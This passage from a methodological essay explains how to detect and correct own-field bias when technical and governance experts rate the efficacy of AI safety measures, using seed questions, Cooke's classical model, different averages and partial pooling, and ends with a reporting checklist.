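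| Technical experts' extra | Governance experts' extra | Higher standing of technical measures (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −10 |

Recruiting more experts from the two fields makes the four averages more precise but doesn't add a fifth. Neutral raters add two averages, one for each kind of measure, but only one unknown, their generosity, which makes six averages and six unknowns. If neutral raters give technical measures 26% and governance measures 22%, *q* is 4, so the extra is 6 points for technical experts and 14 for governance experts.

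This works only if the neutral raters are unbiased. Suppose they rate technical measures 3 points too high relative to governance measures. Then the true value of *q* is 1, and the true extras are 9 and 11. The two extras still add up to 20, so their error changes how the analyst divides the gap between the fields but not the gap's average size.

Experts from a third field can replace the neutral raters. If technical, governance and security experts all rate measures from all three fields, there are nine averages from which to estimate eight unknowns. The ratings from security experts who have no stake in the choice between filters and licensing can then be used to compare those two measures. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) uses outsiders in a similar way. It analyses yes/no judgements of posts from six online communities and lets the difference between insiders and outsiders vary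 by community.

Statistical software will still estimate an extra for each of two fields if the model leaves out *q*, so an analyst can overlook the problem. Ward and colleagues report that judges in the Global North favoured papers from their own region by 0.03 points more than judges in the Global South did. Their model had no term for a general difference between Northern and Southern papers. The averages would be the same if both regions favoured their own papers equally and every judge rated Northern papers 0.015 points higher. A difference this small hardly matters there, but the same omission in a survey of AI measures could lead a ministry to distrust the wrong field.

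### Favouring one's own or marking down the other

Neutral raters can't show whether experts overrate their own field or underrate the other. In the example, technical experts' ratings are 4 points above the neutral raters' for technical measures and 2 points below for governance measures. The experts may overrate their own measures by 4 points and underrate the others by 2. Or they may rate all measures 2 points lower in general, but add 6 points for their own field. The ranking of the measures is the same either way, but a ministry that wants to multiply a measure's efficacy by a baseline risk also needs the efficacy value to be accurate.

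Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, separated the two among university examiners by hiding information from them. At Maastricht University, a random group of students wrote only an ID number on their final exams, while the rest also wrote their names, from which graders could often infer nationality. The sample contained 1,495 exams and 42 graders. The calculation compares students of the same kind with and without visible names:

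favouring one's own = score of matching students with names − score of matching students without

marking down others = score of non-matching students without names − score of non-matching students with

Students who shared the grader's nationality scored 0.165 standard deviations higher when their names were visible, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Other students scored no lower with visible names, so graders seem to have favoured their own nationality without marking down anyone else.

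The method assumes that graders treat nameless exams neutrally. Suppose half the students match the grader, who adds 10 points for any student known to match. Each nameless exam has an even chance of coming from a matching student, so the grader might add 5 points to all of them. Compared with nameless exams, named exams would then gain 5 points if the student matches and lose 5 if not. The analyst would conclude that the grader marks some students down, when the grader marks nobody down. Feld and colleagues tested for this pattern and rejected it on what they call very strong evidence, but for nationality the p-value was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

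The field of an AI measure is much harder to hide than a name. Any description of a licensing law, for example, reveals that it belongs to governance. But organisers can hide who proposed a measure, and for a mixed measure such as an audit, they can choose whether to mention engineers or regulators.

### Four causes of a gap

An own-field gap can have at least four causes. Specialists may know something that outsiders don't. They may have joined the field because they already believed in its measures. They may have a personal or financial interest in the result. Or specialists and outsiders may have read the question differently; for example, governance experts may picture strict audits while engineers picture advisory ones.

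The second cause, people choosing the field they already think works better, can produce a large gap even if experts neither favour their own field nor know more about it. Suppose technical and governance measures work equally well, but students misjudge the difference by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Those who think technical measures work better become engineers, and the others go into governance. If nobody changes their mind, the engineers will on average rate technical measures about 8 points above governance measures, and the governance experts will do the reverse. This own-field gap of about 8 points would not help a ministry tell which measures work.

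Some evidence of such sorting comes from economics. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2019) describes how Jelveh and colleagues estimated economists' political leanings from the words in their papers and found that these leanings correlated with their specialities. People with similar politics may choose the same speciality, but working in a speciality may also change their politics.

The causes lead to different expectations about what will change the gap.

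| Cause | If experts share evidence | If the question fixes the definitions | If ratings affect funding | On seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | Outsiders move towards specialists | Little change | No change | Specialists are more accurate about their own field |
| Joining a field they already believed in | Little change | Little change | No change | Specialists are too optimistic about their own field |
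| Personal or financial interest | Little change | Little change | The gap grows | No gap if nothing is at stake |
| Different readings | The gap shrinks if experts notice the misunderstanding | The gap disappears | No change | No gap if the questions are precise |

These expectations are simplifications, and more than one cause may contribute to a gap. An engineer might have joined her field because she believed in filters, learnt a lot about them since, and come to depend on them for her salary. No single test separates all four causes. For example, a gap caused by either interest or different readings should disappear on precise seed questions with nothing at stake, so to tell these two apart the organisers would also have to vary the definitions or the stakes.

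### Fixing definitions and varying stakes

Organisers can test whether the gap arises because respondents interpret the measures differently by giving a random half of them a short description of each measure and the other half a detailed one. If the gap is 10 points with short descriptions and 4 with detailed ones, different interpretations probably account for about 6 points. With a small sample, giving each person detailed descriptions of a random half of the measures and short descriptions of the rest is more precise, because each person's general preference for their own field then cancels out. However, people who have read several detailed descriptions may start to imagine similar details for the other measures.

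Varying the stakes honestly is harder, because organisers shouldn't tell half the panel that their ratings will decide a budget if this is false. The ministry could agree to see ratings from only a random half of the respondents and use those in its funding decision, and the organisers could tell each respondent which half they are in. If the gap is larger among respondents whose ratings the ministry will see, interest is a likely cause. If the gap is the same in both halves, interest could still be a cause, since people may defend their field out of habit or to protect its reputation.

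### Sharing evidence

If the gap exists because specialists know more, outsiders' ratings should move towards the specialists' ratings when specialists share what they know. Organisers should share reasons and evidence but not anyone's ratings, to limit conformity.

One attempt to settle a disagreement about AI in this way had little success. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. One side put it at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The journalist Dylan Matthews argues that unequal access to information can't explain the disagreement, because participants saw much new information and contrary opinion without changing their beliefs dramatically.

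That is some evidence that missing knowledge wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so these participants may have been harder to persuade than most experts. They were also arguing about the size of a risk, and experts might agree more easily on evidence about a particular measure, such as how often a filter failed in tests.

### Seed questions

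Seed questions have true answers, so they can show which group is wrong. Seed questions about AI measures would have to be about partial results, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter blocked in a test that hasn't yet been published. Suppose the answer is 60%. If engineers say 62% on average and governance experts say 45%, the 17-point gap arises because the governance experts are too pessimistic. The gap would be the same size if the engineers were too optimistic, saying 77% while governance experts said 60%.

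One answer isn't enough to distinguish a general tendency from a lucky or unlucky guess. Ban and Mansour (2018), in *Are All Experts Equally Good?*, had far more data because companies announce their earnings every quarter. They calculated how much each stock-market analyst had overestimated or underestimated each company's earnings on average, and corrected the analyst's next forecast by that amount. This correction alone made the combined forecasts 15% more accurate for one group of large companies and 22% more accurate for another. Giving more weight to the analysts whom a model predicted would be most accurate improved accuracy by only 3% and 5%. So these analysts differed much more in their consistent biases than in their expertise.

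The biases depended on both the analyst and the company. Grouping analysts by employer made the corrected forecasts less accurate, which suggests that the bias came mainly from the individual analyst rather than the employer. AI experts might also vary more within a field than between fields, but nobody has a comparable record of their judgements about safeguards.

Specialists aren't always more accurate than other people about their own subject. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions about topics such as AI, climate change and pandemics. This might mean that subject knowledge helped very little, or that it helped about as much as the superforecasters' forecasting skill. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*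 reports that both groups underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters especially. These results don't show whether specialists judge measures accurately, but they are a reason to test specialists' knowledge rather than assume it.

A seed question may also reveal errors that don't fit neatly under any of the four causes. The geologists described by Whitehead and Curtis made such errors, probably because they saw the structures they were used to seeing.

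### Changing who proposed it

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge a statement by its content or its source. They showed 15 statements to 2,425 economists in 19 countries. For each statement, they randomly assigned respondents to see a mainstream economist's name, a less mainstream economist's name, or no name. For example, some read a passage from Adam Smith with Karl Marx's name on it.

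Replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, and removing the name lowered it by more than a third of one. Yet 82% of respondents said people should judge a statement only by its content.

A name can be useful information, however, if some people are more reliable than others. Javdani and Chang reasoned that if economists use the name this way, those who know a subject should depend on it less than those who don't. They found that changing or removing the name affected the two groups similarly. It also affected economists with different political views very differently, and didn't affect how confident respondents were. Javdani and Chang conclude that the economists were biased, which is plausible, but a specialist might also have good reason to trust a source. The effect may also be smaller for ordinary claims,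 because the researchers chose statements likely to provoke an ideological reaction.

An AI survey could use this test without false names. If engineers and lawyers wrote an audit proposal together, the organisers could truthfully tell half the respondents that engineers helped to write it and the other half that lawyers did. If both groups rate the proposal higher when told that their own field helped to write it, differences in knowledge of audits can't be the reason, because chance decided who read which description. But the experts may still have good reasons to trust their own colleagues.

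### People who change field

Experts who change fields can help show how much of a difference in ratings existed before the move and how much developed afterwards. Suppose engineers who later move into policy work rate governance measures at 28% before they move, while engineers who stay rate them at 20%. Two years later, the movers give 34% and the stayers 21%. Eight points of this 13-point difference existed before the move, which suggests that people join a field they already believe in. The other five points developed afterwards, and could be due to new knowledge or a new vested interest. If the movers' ratings began to rise as soon as they accepted the job, before they had learnt much, that would point to vested interest.

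Few experts change field, so this test needs a large panel and several years. Saeri and colleagues suggest tracking how experts' judgements change as AI improves. If researchers also asked about measures and recorded people's work each time, they could follow those who change field. With a single survey, they can only ask about previous jobs, and people may not accurately remember what they used to believe.

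### Scenarios that everyone rates

Experts may also mean different things by "very effective". Survey researchers deal with this by asking everyone to rate the same short scenarios, called *anchoring vignettes*. A scenario might describe a safeguard that prevents 30 of every 100 attacks. If governance experts rate this safeguard "very effective" and engineers rate it "moderately effective", the two fields use the scale differently. The analyst can then compare each person's rating of a real measure with their rating of the scenario.

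Scenarios can also test for partiality. Organisers could ask a random half of the respondents to rate a filter that prevents 30 of every 100 attacks, and the other half to rate a licensing law that prevents just as many. If engineers rate the filter higher than the law, and governance experts do the reverse, better knowledge of how well the measures work can't explain the difference, because the scenarios give that information. The scenarios must not differ in cost or side effects, or respondents may be rating those instead. The test can't detect partiality that affects experts' beliefs about how many attacks a measure prevents, since the scenario supplies that number.

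None of the surveys of AI measures by Schuett, Uuk, O'Brien and their colleagues tested for an own-field gap using randomised descriptions, changed labels, people who switched field or fixed scenarios, though other researchers may have done so. Randomised descriptions and changed labels would be the easiest to add to a future survey, because they need only different versions of the questionnaire.

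### False alarms

Results can depend heavily on decisions made after the answers arrive, such as how to sort respondents into fields. For *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 54 experts to rate five measures against AI disinformation, then sorted 32 different descriptions of the respondents' jobs into seven categories. Four categories contain only three people each. They put a consultant who administers a certification programme for C2PA, a technical standard for tracing where images and videos come from, in the category for ethics, law and governance. They put someone who promotes the same standard in the category for provenance, standards and infrastructure.

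Both decisions are defensible. But if the consultant rated such standards highly, the rating would count as an outsider's praise under one coding and as a specialist's preference under the other. In a group of three people who gave ratings of 7, 4 and 4, moving the person who gave the 7 to another group lowers the average from 5 to 4. Loth and colleagues published their coding and didn't test for an own-field gap, so their coding didn't affect any result about one. Anyone who tests for such a gap should set the rules for coding people's fields before looking at the ratings.

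Loth and colleagues had expected experts to split into one camp that favours technical measures and another that favours regulation. They concluded that there were no such camps because the ratings of each measure had a single peak. But ratings can have a single peak even when the own-field gap is large. Two equal groups with bell-shaped ratings produce two peaks only if their averages differ by more than twice the standard deviation within each group. The overall standard deviation in this survey was about 1.5 points, so two such groups could differ by about 2 points on the seven-point scale without producing two peaks. Regulation got the highest average rating and technical detection the lowest, although AI researchers and developers were the largest group. This is weak evidence against strong technical favouritism, but the paper doesn't compare ratings by profession.

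Too few ratings from outsiders can also create a false gap. Suppose everyone agrees on two governance measures: strict audits remove 40% of a risk and a voluntary pledge removes 10%. If governance experts mostly rate the audits and engineers mostly rate the pledge, governance experts will appear to favour governance measures. The model's term for a measure's general standing corrects this only if people from both fields rate each measure.

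*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) examines how users of a social network rate notes on each other's posts, and simulates raters who mostly rate notes from their own side. If 90% of the ratings in a survey were similarly for the rater's own field, the analyst would need nearly three times as many ratings as in a balanced survey to estimate *d* equally precisely (1 / (4 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 2.8). If respondents rated only their own field, every rating would include *d*, and the analyst couldn't separate it from the overall mean.

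The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. If an analyst tests 27 measures for gaps and none has a real one, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 75% (1 − 0.95²⁷), assuming the tests are independent. The analyst can guard against this by randomly shuffling the respondents' fields 1,000 times and recording the largest gap on any measure each time. The largest gap in the real data is convincing only if few shuffles produce one as large. Ward and colleagues used a similar check when they shuffled the features of papers. The share of variation due to judges' different tastes fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the pattern wasn't an artifact of their model.

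A model in which *d* varies by measure also reduces the effect of chance on extreme results. Suppose the average gap is 8 points, true gaps vary between measures with a standard deviation of 5, and one measure has an estimated gap of 20 with a standard error of 10. The best estimate for that measure is 8 + (20 − 8) × 25 / (25 + 100), or about 10 points.

Comparing an expert with the average for her field is also misleading when the group is small, because her own rating pulls the average towards her. If three governance experts give ratings of 40%, 20% and 20%, the first is 13 points above the group's average but 20 points above her two colleagues. This makes the field look more united than it is. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* avoids the error by comparing each person's rating with the average of the others in the group.

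## Correcting for own-field bias when combining answers

An analyst who finds an own-field gap still has to give the ministry one estimate for each measure. Every correction for the gap depends on an assumption about who is right, which the ratings can't confirm. The table lists corrections roughly in order of how strong their assumptions are. Its first row repeats the invented ratings used earlier, with the technical experts' figure first.

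| Correction | Technical measures | Governance measures | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report each field's average separately | 30% and 25% | 20% and 35% | Nothing |
| Give each field equal weight | 27.5% | 27.5% | Both fields overrate their own measures equally |
| Drop own-field ratings | 25% | 20% | Outsiders are right, and both fields are equally generous |
| Drop own-field ratings and adjust for generosity | 22.5% | 22.5% | Outsiders are right, and both fields favour their own measures equally |
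| Subtract the 10-point gap from own-field ratings | 22.5% | 22.5% | The same |

Reporting each field's answers separately is always worthwhile, but it leaves the ministry to reconcile them. Weighting the fields equally stops the result from depending on how many experts each field sent, but it gives members of a small field a lot of influence. With eight technical experts and two governance experts, each governance expert counts four times as much as a technical one. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, equal field weights in this example raise the standard error of the average from 4.7 points to 5.9.

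Dropping own-field ratings stops experts from judging their own work, but it also means that different people rate each kind of measure. Technical measures then lead by 25% to 20%, only because the governance experts who rate them rate everything 5 points higher than the technical experts do. Subtracting 2.5 points from the governance experts' ratings and adding 2.5 to the technical experts' restores the tie, at 22.5%.

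Subtracting the gap gives the same answer and keeps everyone's ratings. The technical experts' 30% becomes 20%, the governance experts' 35% becomes 25%, and both kinds of measure average 22.5%. But the result depends on how accurately the gap is estimated. With 25 experts from each field, a 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the corrected average could be between 19% and 26%.

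### What the tie takes for granted

The tie holds only if each field adds 10 points to its own measures. Other splits of the 20 points fit the ratings equally well but give different corrected results.

| Technical experts add | Governance experts add | Technical measures, corrected | Governance measures, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 27.5% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 14 | 24.5% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
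| 20 | 0 | 17.5% | 27.5% |

The generosity adjustment doesn't avoid this problem. If governance experts add 20 points to their own measures and technical experts add nothing, governance experts are the less generous group, because they rate technical measures at 25%, while technical experts rate them at 30%. An analyst who lowered the governance experts' ratings would be correcting in the wrong direction. Raters assumed to be neutral can help the analyst choose between the rows, if that assumption is right.

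Even an analyst who knew that experts in both fields rate their own field's measures 10 points higher than outsiders do wouldn't know how well the measures work. Both kinds of measure have an efficacy of 22.5% if outsiders are right, or 32.5% if insiders rate them higher because they know more. The uncorrected figure of 27.5% is right if exactly half the gap comes from knowledge. For a baseline risk of 10%, either measure would reduce the risk by between 2.25 and 3.25 percentage points. The ministry should see both figures, because the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking but could determine whether either measure is worth its cost.

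### Cooke's classical model

The remaining correction is to test individual experts rather than make assumptions about their fields. Analysts could instead ask experts how much weight they deserve, but Falconer and colleagues cite research in which women ranked their own expertise lower than men did. Reputation may be no better a guide, as the mathematician Roger Cooke reports in *Resources* that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

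The study of Brexit and food prices used Cooke's *classical model*, which weights experts by their answers to seed questions. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. If she judges her uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values will fall below her low value, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high value.

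The *calibration score* measures how well her results fit this pattern. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula. Let *s* be the share of true values that fell in each of the four intervals, *p* the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and *n* the number of seed questions:

I = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

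calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × n × I

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the pattern this badly by chance, so a higher score is better.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also uses an *information score*. This score measures how concentrated her answers are compared with a uniform distribution over an interval slightly wider than the range of all the experts' answers. Her weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores. Analysts often give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

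TU Delft's *The calibration score of the DM (2)*, part of an online course, works through a fictional example with three experts and five seed questions.

| Expert | True values within the expert's range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | Less than 0.01% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

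Of the five true values, none fell below Expert B's low value, two fell between the low and middle values, two between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. That makes *I* about 0.183 and the test statistic 2 × 5 × 0.183 = 1.83. A chi-squared variable exceeds 1.83 about 61% of the time. Expert C missed once more than B but gave much narrower ranges, so C gets more weight. Expert A gave the narrowest ranges but missed every time, so A gets almost no weight. On one question, where the true value was 47, the performance-weighted panel's middle estimate is 42.8 and the equally weighted panel's is 34.3.

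Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the model doesn't adjust experts' answers, though the word "calibration" might suggest it does. It changes only how much each expert counts, so it can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares. If technical experts do better on the seed questions and receive 70% of the total weight, technical measures lead by 28.5% to 24.5% in the invented table. The weights then depend on tested accuracy rather than on who happened to be recruited, but the technical experts' ratings still include any bias towards their own field.

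### Performance weights against equal weights

The model is useful only if people who do well on seed questions also do well on other questions. In one early comparison, researchers found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) doubts that this result would carry over to other questions, because those researchers measured success with the model's own formula, on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights.

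Later tests used some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

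Performance weights did better in these comparisons because they produced narrower ranges, even though their average calibration score on the held-back questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. For a ministry that mainly wants a central estimate, the advantage may be small. *The Classical Model*, a book chapter, notes that equal weights frequently do well for central estimates, and that performance weights are better for describing uncertainty.

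Cooke and colleagues also compared errors in central estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted panel, and 1.46 times as large as those of a panel that combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights. The ratio of these figures suggests that equal weighting produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting did. Most of the improvement over averaging middle values came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which needs no seed questions.

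Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of these favourable tests, though the data are public. Other researchers' results have been less favourable. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted it from weights based on the others, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers later found no significant difference in 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight for predicting that same question.

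Some experts seem to be consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel to see how much panels would vary if no expert were consistently better than another. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies. They also report that only 133 of 516 experts passed a standard test of calibration, so a panel chosen by reputation may contain few people who judge their own uncertainty well.

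The weights given to experts can be unstable. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and the weights of seven of those ranged from zero to 100%. In Nane and Cooke's analysis of the same panel, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. The experts tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so choosing among them can do little to correct those errors.

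### Seed questions for AI

Ten was the most common number of seed questions in the 49 studies. Some studies covered subjects closer to governance than to engineering, such as whether grants increased children's enrolment in health insurance, where organisers could use enrolment figures. No such figures exist for AI catastrophes, so organisers have to ask about partial results, as these questions do.

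| Near-term question | Field it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What share of dangerous requests will a named filter block in a test that nobody has published yet? | Technical | Attackers who switch to another model |
| How many days after a named model's release will somebody publish a way to jailbreak it? | Technical | Whether anyone could do serious harm with it |
| How many of 20 named companies will publish an outside audit by the end of next year? | Governance | Whether the audits find anything |
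| In what share of its inspections will a regulator order a company to change something? | Governance | Whether the change lowers the risk |
| What share of gene-synthesis companies will fill a test order that screening should stop? | Biosecurity | Buyers who find a company outside the test |

Good questions are hard to find because nobody on the panel must already know the answers, and this is hard to ensure if some members work for the company that ran the test. Cooke and colleagues' 2019 paper suggests looking for unpublished measurements and having a subject specialist on the analysis team. Questions should also be reasonably independent. An expert who misjudges a filter will get all five questions about its test wrong, so those five are closer to one question than to five. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for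 related questions. The choice of score also matters. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five ways of scoring 6,864 estimates and found that they behaved differently.

The seed questions should come equally from both fields. If most of them are about filters, engineers will also get more weight on licensing laws, which they may know little about. Analysts can calculate separate weights for each kind of measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested a similar approach on language models. A single weight for each model worked well when the model's quality was stable across subjects, but weights by subject did better overall. Weights by subject helped most when the researchers added unreliable models to the pool. These results are only suggestive for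 human experts.

Separate weights would need at least ten seed questions per field. They also bring back the own-field problem, because specialists will probably do best on seeds from their own field and so get the most weight on its measures. If each field gets 80% of the weight on its own measures, technical measures average 29% and governance measures 32%, both closer to the insiders' ratings. That is an improvement only if insiders who are accurate about the seeds are also accurate about catastrophes, and they may not be. An engineer has little reason to exaggerate how well a filter will do in a test when the result is due next month, but nobody will ever check her estimate of how much the filter lowers the risk of an epidemic.

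When usable seed questions can't be found, equal weights are the sensible default. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) notes that equal weights at least avoid uncertainty about the weights.

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Whatever the weights, the analyst has to choose which type of average to use. Suppose five experts put the baseline risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. To find the *geometric mean of odds*, the analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

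| Answers (invented figures) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% | 9.6% | 2% | 2.3% |
| The highest answer rises to 80% | 17.6% | 2% | 3.3% |
| The lowest answer falls to 0.001% | 9.6% | 2% | 0.9% |

One alarmed expert can nearly double the mean, while one very confident optimist hardly affects it but can more than halve the geometric mean of odds. Neither expert affects the median, which is a drawback if the alarmed expert is the only one who understands the danger.

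The geometric mean of odds gives consistent answers whether the question is about the harm or its absence. For answers of 1% and 99%, it is 50%, whereas the geometric mean of the *probabilities* is about 10%. But the geometric mean of odds suits baseline risks better than efficacies, because a single efficacy of 0% makes the result zero and a negative efficacy has no odds. For efficacy, the median is a reasonable main figure and the mean is a useful check.

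Extreme answers are common. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The mean of the experts' middle values was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts make so many extreme errors that averages may not stabilise as more answers are added.

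Taking the median doesn't correct for a panel with more experts from one field. If eight technical and two governance experts each give their field's average rating from the invented table, the mean puts technical measures 6 points ahead, at 29% to 23%. The median puts them 10 points ahead, at 30% to 20%, because the governance experts' ratings don't affect it. Analysts should therefore take the median within each field and then average the two medians.

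Experts' ranges need to be combined by mixing their distributions, because averaging the ends can hide disagreement between fields. If engineers think audits remove 5% to 15% of a risk and governance experts think they remove 45% to 55%, averaging the ends gives 25% to 35%, a range that neither field believes. Mixing the two distributions gives a range of roughly 5% to 55%, which covers both fields' estimates.

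### Partial pooling for small fields

Reporting by field is least reliable where a field has few members. *Partial pooling* moves a small group's average towards the overall average, and moves it further the less data the group has:

pooled estimate = overall average + w × (group average − overall average)

w = variance between fields / (variance between fields + variance within a field / number of people)

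Suppose the whole panel gives audits 30%, but three security experts average 50%. Individual ratings within a field have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the fields' true averages have a standard deviation of 8. Then *w*, the weight on the security experts' own average, is 64 / (64 + 225/3), or 0.46, and their pooled estimate is 39%. With 30 security experts, the pooled estimate would be 48%.

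The method treats a small group's unusual answer as partly luck, so it pulls that group's estimate towards the majority, even when the group is three people who are the only ones on the panel to have audited a model. With just two or three fields, there is also too little data to show how much fields really differ, so the analyst has to assume a figure. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of ways to combine forecasts, notes that such assumptions affect how the opinions combine. Analysts should try a smaller and a larger figure and publish the unpooled averages too.

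### When a correction throws away knowledge

Specialists can fairly object that all these corrections penalise them for knowing their subject. Li's study of grant reviewers found that insiders were both biased and better informed, so a correction for bias can lose more accuracy by discounting their knowledge than it gains by reducing their bias.

Suppose insiders rate their own measures 8 points too high on average, and their group's estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Outsiders have no bias, but they know less, so their estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points. Each group's typical error is the square root of the sum of the squares of its bias and standard deviation.

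| Ratings used (invented figures) | Bias | Random error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders only | 8 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Outsiders only | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 6.3 | 7.5 |

Dropping the insiders raises the typical error from 7.5 points to 12. Dropping them would help only if their bias were greater than about 20 points. Even using the insiders alone would be better than leaving them out.

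If the analyst knew that the insiders' bias was 8 points, subtracting it would lower their typical error from 8.9 points to 4. But if the insiders had no bias, subtracting 8 points would raise their typical error from 4 points to 8.9. When nobody knows how much of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings comes from bias, weighting the fields equally gives a good main estimate, because it uses the insiders' knowledge without accepting their ratings in full.

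### A reporting checklist

A report can show how much the corrections matter by redoing the ranking with each one. The ratings below are invented, but their averages match the earlier table.

| | Filters | Licensing | Incident reporting | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts' ratings | 45% | 26% | 14% | 15% |
| Governance experts' ratings | 39% | 44% | 26% | 11% |
| Equal field weights | 42% | 35% | 20% | 13% |
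| Own-field ratings dropped, generosity adjusted | 36.5% | 28.5% | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Only governance experts favour their own field | 42% | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| Only technical experts favour their own field | 32% | 35% | 20% | 3% |

Filters and licensing are the top two measures under every correction, so the ministry can concentrate on them without settling which field is partial. It can't tell which of the two is better, because licensing overtakes filters if only the technical experts are partial. The last row subtracts 20 points from the technical experts' 15% for unlearning, which gives an impossible −5%, so they probably don't add 20 points to their estimate for every measure from their own field.

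A report that combines experts' answers should include:

- the number of people from each field who were invited, started and finished, and the rule that assigned them to a field
- each field's average and spread for every measure, before and after any discussion
- the main method of combining answers, which the analysts should choose before they see any ratings, and the result with at least one other kind of average
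- the estimated own-field gap with its margin of error
- the ranking with equal field weights, with own-field ratings dropped, and with the gap assigned to one field, to the other and to both equally
- the efficacy of each leading measure if outsiders are right and if insiders are right
- for performance weights, the seed questions, their answers, each expert's scores without names, and how far the weights change when the analysts leave out some of the questions
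- the individual ratings without names, if the panel is large enough to protect people's identities, so that others can try a different correction
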